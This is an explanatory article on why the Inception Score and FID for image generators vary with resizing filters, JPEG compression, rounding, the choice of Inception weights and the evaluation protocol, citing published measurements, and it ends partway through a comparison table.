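# Why Inception Score and FID differ between implementations, and what shared evaluation services do about it

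## What the Inception Score and FID measure, and the steps that produce a score

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures, sometimes guided by a class label such as "golden retriever" or by a line of text. To tell whether a new generator beats older ones, researchers have relied for about ten years on two automatic scores. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Inception Score (IS), and *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Both are named after Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. To compute either score, a program passes a large batch of generated pictures through Inception and condenses the outputs into one number. A higher IS or a lower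 FID is better.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that using a different resizing routine or file format can change the same model's FID considerably.

### Why researchers score samples

Log-likelihood, an older measure from statistics, is the average logarithm of the probability that a generative model assigns to real images it did not see in training. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes it as the de facto standard for training and evaluating generative models.

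Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators of the late 2010s. In a GAN, the generator trains against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator maps a vector of random noise to a picture. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) points out that the generator has no explicit formula for the distribution its pictures follow. We can therefore draw as many pictures as we like without knowing how probable any of them was.

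For a while researchers estimated the likelihood from samples instead. The Parzen window method places a small Gaussian bump on each generated image, treats the average of the bumps as the model's distribution, and computes the likelihood of held-out images under that distribution. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) says the method performs poorly in high-dimensional spaces but uses it because nothing better was available. An image has one dimension for each colour channel of each pixel, so even a small image has thousands. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) reports a test on patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, where getting close to the true value would already take an infeasible number of samples. It also warns that the method can rank models differently from other estimates and is fairly easy to game.

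A known likelihood is not enough to evaluate a model. Heusel and colleagues note that it depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the real data, and that single samples can dominate it.

The other option is to ask people. Salimans and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the design of the task and the workers' motivation. They changed drastically when workers got feedback on their mistakes, because the feedback made them much better at spotting flaws. Human studies also cost too much for a team that wants to check hundreds of model variants during development. So Salimans and colleagues looked for a number that a program could compute from the samples alone.

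### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues wanted two things from a generator. Each picture should show something recognisable, so Inception should put most of its probability on a few classes. And the pictures taken together should be varied, so the classes should be spread widely over the whole batch. Write $p(y|x)$ for the probabilities that Inception assigns to the classes $y$ when it processes image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the average of those probabilities over all generated images. Then

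$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big), \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\ln\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}.$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an image's class probabilities equal the batch average and grows as they move away from it. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

A two-class example shows how the Inception Score is calculated. Suppose half the images belong to each class, and Inception gives every image probability 0.9 for its own class and 0.1 for the other. The batch average is then 0.5 for each class. Every image contributes $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$, and the score is $\exp(0.368)$, or about 1.44. If Inception gave every image probability 1 for its own class, the score would be 2. The score would be 1 if Inception could not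 tell the classes apart, or if all the images came from a single class, however sharp they were, because each image's probabilities would then match the batch average.

Barratt and Sharma derive the limits of the IS from its logarithm, which equals $H(y) - H(y|x)$, the entropy (a measure of spread) of the batch average minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions. In the toy case that is 0.693 minus 0.325. The difference always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes the IS lies between 1 and 1,000. Real photographs score far below 1,000. With a PyTorch version of Inception-v3, Barratt and Sharma measured about 64 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10 for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection.

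The evidence that the score tracks human judgment was respectable but narrow. Mechanical Turk workers correctly classified 78.7 percent of an even mixture of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1 percent of generated images by IS, accuracy dropped to 71.4 percent, so the high-scoring images were somewhat harder to tell from real ones. Models whose output had collapsed onto a few pictures scored low, and real images scored highest. They also cautioned that the score is a rough guide for models trained on some other objective, and that optimising it directly produces adversarial examples, images that fool a classifier without resembling the class it assigns.

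Another flaw in the Inception Score is that its formula doesn't use real images. A generator that repeatedly produced the same perfectly classifiable image for each class would get the maximum score of 1000.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing generated images with real ones. They represented each image by its features, the 2,048 numbers that Inception's last pooling layer outputs just before classification.

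Two distributions are equal, in principle, when every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues chose polynomials of the features as that family and, for practical reasons, kept only the first two kinds: the mean of each feature, and the covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least beyond what those two quantities fix. They therefore treated both sets of features as Gaussian and took the Fréchet distance between the two:

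$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(S_1 + S_2 - 2(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $m_1$ and $S_1$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the generated images' features, $m_2$ and $S_2$ are those of the real images' features, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Papers report this squared distance without taking its square root. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the name to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between probability distributions. The better-known Fréchet distance between curves is a different measure.

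With a single feature, the covariance matrices are just variances, and the trace term becomes $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2s_1s_2$, or $(s_1 - s_2)^2$. If the means are 0 and 0.1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, FID is $(0-0.1)^2 + (1-1.1)^2 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$.

FID is also the smallest average squared distance that points can travel to turn one Gaussian into the other, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) builds its analysis on this interpretation. In the example, moving each point $x$ to $0.1 + 1.1x$ achieves this minimum. Each point moves by $0.1 + 0.1x$, and the average of that move squared is again 0.02.

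The FID adds up these contributions over the feature space, so it would be about 41 if all 2,048 features were uncorrelated and each differed as in the example. Real differences are spread much less evenly. Lee and Kim compared images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from the COCO collection and got an FID of 14.6. A single direction in feature space accounted for 24 percent of that score, and that direction ran roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject.

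An FID of zero means equal means and covariances, but two non-Gaussian sets of features can share both and still have quite different distributions. Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images in graded steps with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and salt-and-pepper speckle, and by mixing ImageNet pictures into a set of celebrity faces. FID rose with the level of damage and tracked it more consistently than IS did.

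### From a trained model to a number

Both formulas are short, but a program must complete several steps before applying them. Parmar and colleagues described these steps for FID, and IS uses all but the last.

1. Draw samples from the generator, by convention 50,000 (hence the label FID-50K). If the model takes class labels, the evaluator also decides which labels to feed it.
2. Save the images. The generator produces continuous pixel values, and an ordinary image file rounds each to one of 256 levels. JPEG compression discards more.
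3. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size on which Inception-v3 was trained. A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has to shrink and one of 32 by 32 has to grow. Some common routines shrink carelessly and leave aliasing, false patterns that the original did not contain.
4. Run the scoring network. It outputs class probabilities for IS and the 2,048 features for FID, and copies of the network with slightly different weights give different scores to identical images.
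5. Compute the statistics. For IS these are the average class probabilities and the divergences from them, which the usual code calculates separately for ten groups of 5,000 images and then averages. For FID they are a mean vector and a covariance matrix.
6. For FID only, compare the result with the reference statistics, the mean and covariance of the real images' features.

The real images must also be resized and run through a copy of Inception, and the resulting statistics stored. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training set for this and compared the result with statistics from 50,000 generated images. Many researchers now download stored statistics for the real images instead of computing their own. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, uses a file that accompanies ADM, a 2021 diffusion model (a generator that starts from noise and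 removes it step by step). *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) could find no released statistics for two of the older models it covers, so it recomputed them from the training images.

Research teams make some of the choices before any generator exists. They often train on reduced copies of a dataset, such as faces resized from 1024 to 256 pixels, because training at full resolution takes too much compute. The resizing routine they use alters the "real" images themselves.

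### How the scores became standard, and why papers copy them

IS had few competitors at first, and in 2018 Barratt and Sharma still called it the most widely used metric for image generators. By 2021 FID had overtaken it. Parmar and colleagues attributed this to FID being better at capturing variety within a class, fast and easy to compute, and consistent with human perception. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) still calls FID the de facto arbiter of image generation. Papers that report IS now mostly use it as a supplementary metric. For example, *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) lists it "for reference" and keeps FID as its main measure. Researchers have also applied the Fréchet formula to video, audio and protein structures, using other networks instead of Inception.

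A paper that presents a new generator needs a table comparing it with competing models. To score those models afresh, researchers would have to obtain their trained weights or retrain them, which takes a lot of compute, and then generate 50,000 images from each. Copying the published FID takes a minute, and the copied score looks comparable because nearly everyone uses ImageNet, Inception and the label "FID-50K". This habit also helps keep FID in use. Dufour and colleagues give the decade of comparable numbers as one reason why FID persists despite its known faults, and anyone who switches to another metric can no longer fill a table with scores from earlier papers.

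Differences in how scores were produced mattered less when the gaps between methods were wide. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues reported an FID of 12.5 for their training method on the celebrity faces, against 21.4 for the standard one. On today's leaderboards, according to Dufour and colleagues, half a point is enough to change the order. A score copied from another table depends on the code, settings and luck that produced it, and any of these can change it by half a point.

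### Three reasons why equally good models get different numbers

Suppose two papers report FIDs of 2.3 and 2.6 on the same dataset for models that are equally good. The gap can come from the implementation, the evaluation protocol, or random variation, and addressing one of these does little to reduce the others.

The implementation is the code, including its resizing routine, its copy of the network weights and its numerical libraries. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* uses the torch-fidelity package, whose Inception network is a PyTorch translation of the TensorFlow original. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* uses the evaluation code that came with ADM. In principle, the implementation's effect is easy to isolate by running both programs on the same folder of images, since any difference between the results is then due to the code.

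The evaluation protocol covers the choices outside the code, namely the number of images, the reference set, the class labels, and which of several runs goes into the table. The same two papers differ here as well. One reports the lowest FID from three sets of samples, and the other reports the mean over three training runs. Either rule is acceptable if stated, but taking the lowest of three makes a model look better on average than taking the mean. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that FID falls by up to 10 percent when the evaluator generates exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes instead of drawing labels at random, and it keeps such results separate, with a notice. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* re-scored earlier models with balanced labels before comparing them. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), finite-sample bias made FIDs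 from 25,000 images about 0.66 higher than those from 50,000.

A shift that affects every model equally causes no problem within one paper, because the ranking stays the same, as it did at both sample sizes in that last comparison. The shift becomes a problem when someone compares scores from different protocols.

Scores still vary randomly when two teams use the same code and settings. A training seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise added during training. A sampling seed determines which images the trained network generates. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one diffusion model with the same recipe, drew ten sets of images from each and scored them all with one pipeline. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues repeated their image experiments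 eight times and plotted the best, worst and average run. Dufour and colleagues report that most papers today give a single FID from one trained model and one set of samples. A reader therefore cannot tell where in such a range it fell.

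## Preparing the images: resizing, rounding and compression

Resizing images to 299 by 299 pixels and saving them to disk can change FID by more than the difference between recent generators. Parmar and colleagues measured both effects on a collection of face photographs where the scores of recent methods typically differed by less than one FID point. Shrinking the same photographs with two different routines produced sets more than four points apart, and saving photographs as ordinary JPEG files put them 21 points away from the originals.

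### How shrinking works and where it goes wrong

To shrink a picture, a program computes each pixel of the small version from pixels of the large one. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one source pixel and ignores those around it. If a row of pixels alternates between 0 (black) and 255 (white), shrinking it fourfold by reading every fourth pixel, starting from a black pixel, produces a solid black row. Starting one pixel later produces a solid white row. Averaging each group of four gives 127.5, a mid-grey, which is how fine black and white stripes look from far away.

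Grey is the right answer because each pixel in the small row is as wide as four of the old ones, so the row can't show stripes one old pixel wide. Unless the program averages such detail away before it picks the new pixels, the detail turns into a coarser pattern that the original did not contain, which is called aliasing. In a photograph, aliasing makes hair and the rims of glasses look noisy and jagged. Parmar and colleagues also mention a malicious use of aliasing, the "scaling attack", in which someone hides a completely different image inside a large one so that it appears only after careless shrinking.

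Better routines use a filter, a rule that gives nearby source pixels more weight than distant ones. For each new pixel, the program

1. finds the matching point in the large image,
2. gives each source pixel around that point a weight that depends on its distance,
3. scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and
4. adds up the weighted pixel values.

It does this along the rows and then along the columns. The bilinear filter is a triangle, $u(s) = \max(1-|s|, 0)$. The bicubic filter is a smoother, wider curve, and the Lanczos filter is a trimmed version of the theoretically ideal filter.

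These filters prevent aliasing only if they are wide enough. If the shrink factor is 4, the centre of each new pixel falls midway between two source pixels, so the nearest source pixels are 0.5 pixels away and the next are 1.5 pixels away. A routine with a fixed-width bilinear filter gives the two nearest pixels a weight of $u(0.5) = 0.5$ and all the others zero, however much it shrinks the image. An adaptive routine divides the distances by the shrink factor first. It computes $u(0.5/4)$, $u(1.5/4)$ and so on, and ends up with eight source pixels weighted 1/32, 3/32, 5/32, 7/32, 7/32, 5/32, 3/32 and 1/32.

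The fixed filter happens to get the alternating row right because it averages one black and one white pixel, but it fails on slightly wider stripes. On the repeating row 0, 255, 255, 0, it uses only the middle two pixels of each group and returns solid white. If the stripes shift by two pixels, it returns solid black. The eight-pixel filter returns 127.5 in both cases. When the shrink factor is an odd whole number, the fixed filter does no averaging, because the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on a source pixel, which takes all the weight. The result is the same as nearest-neighbour.

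Shrinking an image from 1024 to 299 pixels per side reduces each dimension by a factor of about 3.4, so each new pixel covers nearly twelve old ones. A fixed-width bilinear filter uses only four of them.

PIL, the standard imaging library for Python, widens its filters automatically. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default in the versions that Parmar and colleagues compared, and the popular FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow used those defaults. TensorFlow 2 added an option to widen the filter, but it was off by default. The practice continues in TorchEval, an evaluation library from PyTorch, whose FID code resizes images with a bilinear call that doesn't turn on antialiasing.

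Parmar and colleagues shrank 300 face photographs, enlarged them again and compared them with the originals to see how much information each method kept. The adaptive filters recovered the originals more accurately. When the photographs were shrunk 64-fold, the fixed-width filter did hardly better than nearest-neighbour.

### How far the resizing routine moved FID

The main experiments used FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and StyleGAN2, a strong GAN trained to generate similar images. The table gives FIDs after shrinking the images to 299 pixels. In the first column of scores, both sets contain the same real photographs, so a score near zero means that a resizing routine closely matches PIL's bicubic filter.

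| Routine | Filter widens | Photographs vs. the same photographs shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 images vs. photographs shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 images vs. photographs, same routine for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | yes | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | yes | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | no | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | no | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
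| Nearest-neighbour | no filter | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

On the real photographs, the width of the filter mattered far more than its shape. *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models*, the PyPI page for the code that Parmar and colleagues released, adds results for OpenCV. The bicubic routines of OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow nominally apply the same filter as PIL's bicubic, but each had an FID of 6 or more against it. PIL's other filters had FIDs of 0.75 or less.

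The next column shows how FID can change when a team downloads stored reference statistics and processes its own images with a different library. StyleGAN2's FID rises from 2.98 to 7.45 with the same generator. Even switching from bicubic to bilinear within PIL adds a full point, so avoiding aliasing is not enough to make two scores comparable.

When both sets go through the same routine, the differences are much smaller, and the aliased routines give lower scores. TensorFlow's bilinear gave 2.75 on FFHQ, 8 percent below PIL's bicubic. On MetFaces, a small collection of faces from works of art, it gave 57.45 instead of 65.32, a drop of 12 percent. On the cats and dogs in AFHQ, a set of 512-pixel animal faces, the drop was about 4 percent. Because the shift depends on the dataset, no fixed factor can convert old scores into new ones.

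Parmar and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that shrinking images without aliasing makes FID more sensitive to real differences between the sets. That is plausible, since aliasing scrambles fine detail in both sets, which hides some of their differences. But higher scores alone don't show that the measurement is better, and the experiment included no human ratings that could resolve the question.

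### Images of 256 pixels and smaller

Most current competition on ImageNet is at 256 by 256 pixels, so a scoring program has to enlarge the images by about 17 percent. Enlarging can't cause aliasing, because the larger grid can hold all the detail in the image. The remaining difference is the shape of the filter. The older programs use bilinear, which draws straight lines between neighbouring pixels, and clean-fid uses bicubic, which fits a curve through more of them.

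The effect is smaller than in the worst cases above. The tables on PyPI list FIDs for dozens of published models, computed both with the programs that the original papers used and with clean-fid. Switching to clean-fid raises the score from 6.14 to 6.49 for a StyleGAN2 trained on 30,000 FFHQ faces at 256 pixels, and from 3.87 to 4.08 for one trained on LSUN Church, a set of church photographs. Across all the 256-pixel FFHQ and LSUN models, the increase is between 2 and 8 percent. Still, most of these shifts are well above the variation of about 1.3 percent that Dufour and colleagues measured between equally good ImageNet models.

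The largest shifts in these tables occur with the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, which have to be enlarged more than ninefold. One model's score rises from 11.07 to 12.96, and another's rises 28 percent, from 23.01 to 29.49. Most pixels in the enlarged image are interpolated by the filter, so a different filter produces a visibly different picture. Aliasing does not explain these shifts, because it arises when images are shrunk.

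These shifts don't change the order of the models within any of the FFHQ, LSUN and CIFAR tables, but most of the models' scores are far apart. Two CIFAR-100 models scored 16.44 and 16.74 with the old program and 18.44 and 18.49 with clean-fid, so the gap nearly disappeared. Parmar and colleagues found that the best choice did depend on the resizing routine in two closer comparisons, one between four ways of training StyleGAN2 on only 2,000 faces and the other between successive snapshots of a model that turns horses into zebras. They attribute this to aliasing, but the difference in how the programs enlarge images seems the likelier cause, because the faces were 256 pixels wide and clean-fid lists the horse pictures at 256 pixels too.

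At 256 pixels, IS is less sensitive than FID to the choice of resizing routine. In *StudioGAN*, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) reduced ImageNet photographs to 128, 256 or 512 pixels, then resized them to 299 with four PIL routines, including nearest-neighbour. At 256 pixels, the IS stayed between 259.3 and 260.2 with all four routines. At 512 it varied by about 1 percent, and at 128 it ranged from 167 to 183. (Barratt and Sharma's much lower figure of 64 for ImageNet photographs came from a different copy of the network.) One probable reason for the lower sensitivity is that IS uses only the class probabilities, which barely change when edges get slightly softer, while FID also picks up small shifts in 2,048 features.

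Kang and colleagues also disagree with Parmar and colleagues, who prefer the bicubic filter because it reconstructs the original image better. Kang and colleagues argue that the filter should suit the network, and they chose PIL's bilinear for Inception because it generally gave good classification accuracy and a high IS. At 128 pixels, Inception classified 72.03 percent of the photographs correctly with bilinear and 71.84 percent with bicubic. At 256 pixels, bicubic did better, with 78.26 percent against 78.11. These differences are too small to settle the question, and using the same filter as everyone else matters more than using the better one.

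### Images much larger than 299 pixels

Shrinking an image well avoids false patterns but still discards real detail. Many current text-to-image models produce images of 1024 by 1024 pixels or larger, which keep under 9 percent of their pixels at 299 by 299. The lost detail often includes the fine texture that a new method is supposed to improve. For this reason, *AReA* (2026), which speeds up diffusion models at high resolution, warns that its FIDs reflect layout and colour more than fine detail.

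One way around this is to cut patches out of the large images. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), a study of image compression with diffusion models, cuts both the originals and the reconstructions into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. It uses one grid that starts at the top-left corner and, for images large enough, a second grid shifted by 128 pixels. It never resizes the source images, and the scoring program enlarges each patch only slightly, from 256 to 299 pixels. The patches keep the fine detail, but the score no longer measures whether a whole picture is coherent. Overlapping patches also share content, and the paper acknowledges that it has few patches for a 2,048-dimensional feature space.

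### Resizing the real images

Shrinking the real photographs to make a training set changes what the generator learns as well as what the scoring program compares it with.

Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ from 1024 to 256 pixels in four ways, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version with identical settings, and used PIL's bicubic filter for resizing in every scoring run. The models trained on cleanly shrunk faces got the worst average FID, 6.21. Those trained on aliased faces got 5.13 (PyTorch), 5.08 (TensorFlow) and 4.82 (nearest-neighbour). The standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.23, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. They suggest that clean shrinking keeps more of the original information, which makes the images harder to imitate. A team that prepared its data carelessly could therefore report a better score than a more careful team, and scoring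 both generators with the same program would not reveal the difference.

Aliased images can also disrupt training. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced the successor to StyleGAN2, reports that its models failed to converge properly on the original AFHQ animal faces, because careless shrinking had left stair-step edges that were hard for the new design to reproduce. The team created AFHQv2 by resizing the uncropped originals with PIL's Lanczos filter and dropping about 2 percent of the images for technical reasons. FIDs on the two versions measure distance to different images, even though almost all the animals are the same.

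The real images also have to be prepared the same way as the generator's training images. Kang and colleagues warn against sending the original large photographs straight to the scoring step when the generator trained on small copies. A generator trained on 128-pixel images can't produce detail that those images lacked, so even a perfect one would get a bad score. The real images should go through the same reduction to 128 pixels as the training images before being enlarged to 299 pixels along with the generated ones.

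On ImageNet, everyone who reuses ADM's stored reference file, as *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* does, compares against real images that were resized the same way, whether or not that way is a good one. Researchers who work on an unusual subset have to make their own reference file. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, *Koopman Observers for Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) resized photographs with a bilinear filter until the shorter side measured 74 pixels, then cropped the central 64 by 64 pixels. Anyone who wanted comparable scores would need to copy these steps exactly, including the intermediate size of 74 pixels.

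### Rounding to 256 levels

*Koopman Observers for Diffusion Acceleration* spells out how it rounds a generator's raw output, which runs from −1 to 1, to the 256 levels of an image file:

$$Q(x) = \mathrm{uint8}\big(\mathrm{clip}(127.5(x+1) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 255)\big).$$

The first part scales the values to run from 0 to 255, and the clipping sets any that fall outside this range to the nearest limit. The added 0.5 is easy to forget, but it is needed because converting to an 8-bit integer (uint8) in NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, drops the decimals. Without it, 140.9 becomes 140 instead of 141, and images come out half a level too dark on average. Kang and colleagues recommend the same correction, and found that some popular GAN code also introduced rounding errors when converting training images to another file format.

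Parmar and colleagues found that correct rounding changes FID by less than 0.01. Forgetting to add 0.5 before truncating probably does little harm either, because it shifts brightness by only about half a level, or 0.2 percent of the range. *Wuerstchen* (2023), a paper on a text-to-image model, reports that changing the brightness of real photographs by 10 percent gave an FID of only 0.05 to 0.11 against the originals. In the same test, an 8-bit *palette*, which limits a picture to 256 colours in total, gave an FID of about 28 on photographs from the COCO collection and 31 on celebrity faces.

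### JPEG compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding information that people hardly notice. It separates brightness from colour and stores the colour more coarsely. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the finest most heavily. A quality setting from 0 to 100 controls how heavily it rounds. Even at 100, the coarser colour and slight rounding lose some information. PNG, the other common format, loses no information.

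Parmar and colleagues saved the FFHQ photographs at 256 pixels as JPEG and compared them with PNG copies of the same photographs. The FID was 0.23 at JPEG quality 100, 6.08 at quality 90 and 20.96 at quality 75, the default in PIL, although the files were indistinguishable to the eye. StyleGAN2's images at the same resolution scored 7.28, just over a third of the FID of the real photographs saved at PIL's default quality.

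The damage is smaller for larger images, because shrinking them to 299 pixels averages much of it away. This probably explains the milder results in *Wuerstchen*, where quality 90 gave an FID of 1.7 on COCO photographs and 2.4 on celebrity faces. Quality 70 gave 10.5 and 9.2. According to the paper, such compression alone, with no image generation, produces an FID in the range of the paper's own results.

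All these tests compress one set of images and leave the other alone. If an evaluator compresses both, FID tends to fall, as it does when both sets go through the same aliased routine. *Learning Realistic Human Reposing using Cyclic Self-Supervision* (2021), which generates pictures of people in new poses, found that FID rose when the real and generated images had different JPEG qualities and fell when both were compressed more strongly. *Images as Weight Matrices* (2022) scored its 64-pixel images from JPEG files, which are quicker to save during training, and then repeated the scoring with PNG. Every score got worse, including those of the rival models, but the general trend stayed the same. Some of the worsening may come from selection, since the paper had picked each model's best snapshot by its JPEG score.

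Compressing only the generated images can lower FID too, if the real ones already carry JPEG damage. The photographs in LSUN Church are JPEG files saved at quality 75. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on them at 256 pixels and scored its output at various JPEG qualities. The FID was 4.00 when the output was saved as PNG, and the best score, 3.48, came at JPEG quality 87. FID measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, including traces left by the file format. The generator had learned only some of those traces, and slight compression added some of the rest. That would also explain why the best quality was 87 and not 75, since compressing at 75 would add too much damage to images that already had some. On FFHQ, a dataset of PNG photographs, any compression of the generated images worsened the score.

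Compressing the generated images improves FID on LSUN Church by 13 percent without any change to the model. The same generator scores 4.00 when its images are saved as PNG and can score 3.48 when they are compressed. Parmar and colleagues recommend storing the training images of future datasets as PNG, but that doesn't fix existing datasets.

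## Choosing the scoring network and the code that runs it

After resizing, the scoring program passes each image through Inception. Several networks go by that name, and swapping one for another can change a score as much as careless resizing can. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that one StyleGAN2 face generator had an FID of 5.30 with the official TensorFlow network and 3.69 with the network that comes with PyTorch.

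### Several networks called Inception

Inception-v3 is an architecture, a plan of layers and connections. Training on ImageNet sets its millions of weights. Because training involves randomness, two runs of the same recipe produce different weights, even if both networks classify photographs equally well. Common neural network frameworks, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, each come with their own trained copy.

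TensorFlow also has more than one set of Inception weights in circulation. pytorch-fid is a popular program that computes FID in PyTorch. Its release note *FID Inception weights* explains that the original FID code uses a TensorFlow file dated 5 December 2015, while PyTorch's built-in Inception uses weights from another TensorFlow file, dated 1 March 2016. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) uses a third, dated 28 August 2016, and describes it as the traditional choice. A paper that mentions only "the standard Inception network" could mean any of the three.

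The 2015 file has the strongest claim to be the standard, because the original IS code and TF-GAN, an evaluation library for TensorFlow, also use it. Its network has 1,008 outputs, although ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes. According to a developer thread preserved on Lightrun, *why choose num classes1008 when creating the model*, the extra eight are left over from compatibility with an older system inside Google, and users can ignore them. Barratt and Sharma list the 1,008 outputs among the errors in the usual IS code, but the extra eight raise the highest possible IS only from 1,000 to 1,008. They don't affect FID, which takes its features from an earlier layer.

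The version number does not reliably identify the network. Barratt and Sharma call the network in the original IS code "Inception V2", while FID programs label the same file Inception-v3.

### How equally accurate networks give different scores

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, but the IS also depends on how high that probability is. In the earlier two-class example, Inception gave every image probability 0.9 for its own class, and the IS was about 1.44. Suppose another network gives each image 0.8 for its own class and 0.2 for the other. Every image keeps its label, so accuracy doesn't change. But each image now contributes $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$, so the IS is $\exp(0.193)$, or about 1.21, which is 16 percent lower.

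FID has a similar problem, because the features have no fixed scale. Inception computes its class scores as weighted sums of the 2,048 features, so multiplying every feature by 1.1 and dividing the last layer's weights by 1.1 would not change its predictions. But it would raise every FID by 21 percent, because the covariances and the squared distance between the means would both grow by a factor of 1.21.

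Separately trained networks differ in which details their features respond to, as well as in scale, so the size of the shift in scores depends on the images. This can change the ranking of models, which a pure change of scale would not do.

### The same photographs under three networks

Barratt and Sharma tested this on real photographs, so no generator affected the scores. They computed the IS of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three networks. The last column of the table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly.

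| Network | IS of CIFAR-10 | IS of ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, from the IS code | 11.24 ± 0.11 | 63.0 ± 8.3 | 75.6% |
| PyTorch | 9.74 ± 0.15 | 63.7 ± 7.9 | 77.2% |
| Keras | 10.85 ± 0.18 | 65.9 ± 8.6 | 77.7% |

The TensorFlow network's score is 15 percent higher than the PyTorch network's on CIFAR-10 but 1 percent lower on ImageNet, so no fixed factor converts one network's scores into another's. The PyTorch and Keras networks differ by only half a percentage point in accuracy, yet the Keras score is 11.5 percent higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 percent higher on ImageNet. The ± figures give the spread between ten groups of 5,000 images. They are not margins of error for the gaps between networks, since all three networks processed the same photographs.

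Part of the sensitivity comes from the exponential at the end of the formula. Before that step, the TensorFlow and PyTorch figures for CIFAR-10 are 2.42 and 2.28, a difference of only 6 percent.

CIFAR-10 scores are probably more sensitive to the choice of weights than ImageNet scores because Inception's predictions are less certain on CIFAR-10's tiny images. Barratt and Sharma found that the average entropy of these predictions was 4.66 bits on CIFAR-10 and 1.97 bits on ImageNet, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 25 and four classes respectively. Less certain predictions leave more room for two sets of weights to spread the probability differently.

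### Generators scored with more than one program

The scores of generated images also depend on the code. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced JEM, a CIFAR-10 classifier that can also generate images. JEM's IS was 7.13 with code from Barratt and Sharma and 8.76 with code from Du and Mordatch. The published scores of three competing models were 8.3 for Du and Mordatch's model, 8.59 for a GAN called SNGAN and 8.91 for NCSN, a forerunner of diffusion models. JEM ranks last of the four with Barratt and Sharma's code and second with Du and Mordatch's. Only the comparison between JEM's 8.76 and Du and Mordatch's 8.3 is sound, because both scores come from the same code.

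Such gaps can also come from the generator. For Glow, an older type of generator, the same paper lists an FID of 48.9, copied from an earlier publication, and one of 107, computed with the official FID program. The images that scored 107 came from a separate re-implementation of Glow, so the generator may account for much of the difference.

The evidence for FID is cleaner. *A U-Net Based Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) compared BigGAN, an established GAN, with the new U-Net GAN, scoring both with PyTorch's built-in network and with the TensorFlow one on faces from FFHQ, celebrity faces from CelebA and animal photographs from COCO. The table also includes StyleGAN2 results from *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, including those for a generator trained on LSUN Cat photographs.

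| Generator and dataset | FID, TensorFlow network | FID, PyTorch's own network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, FFHQ | 5.30 | 3.69 | −30% |
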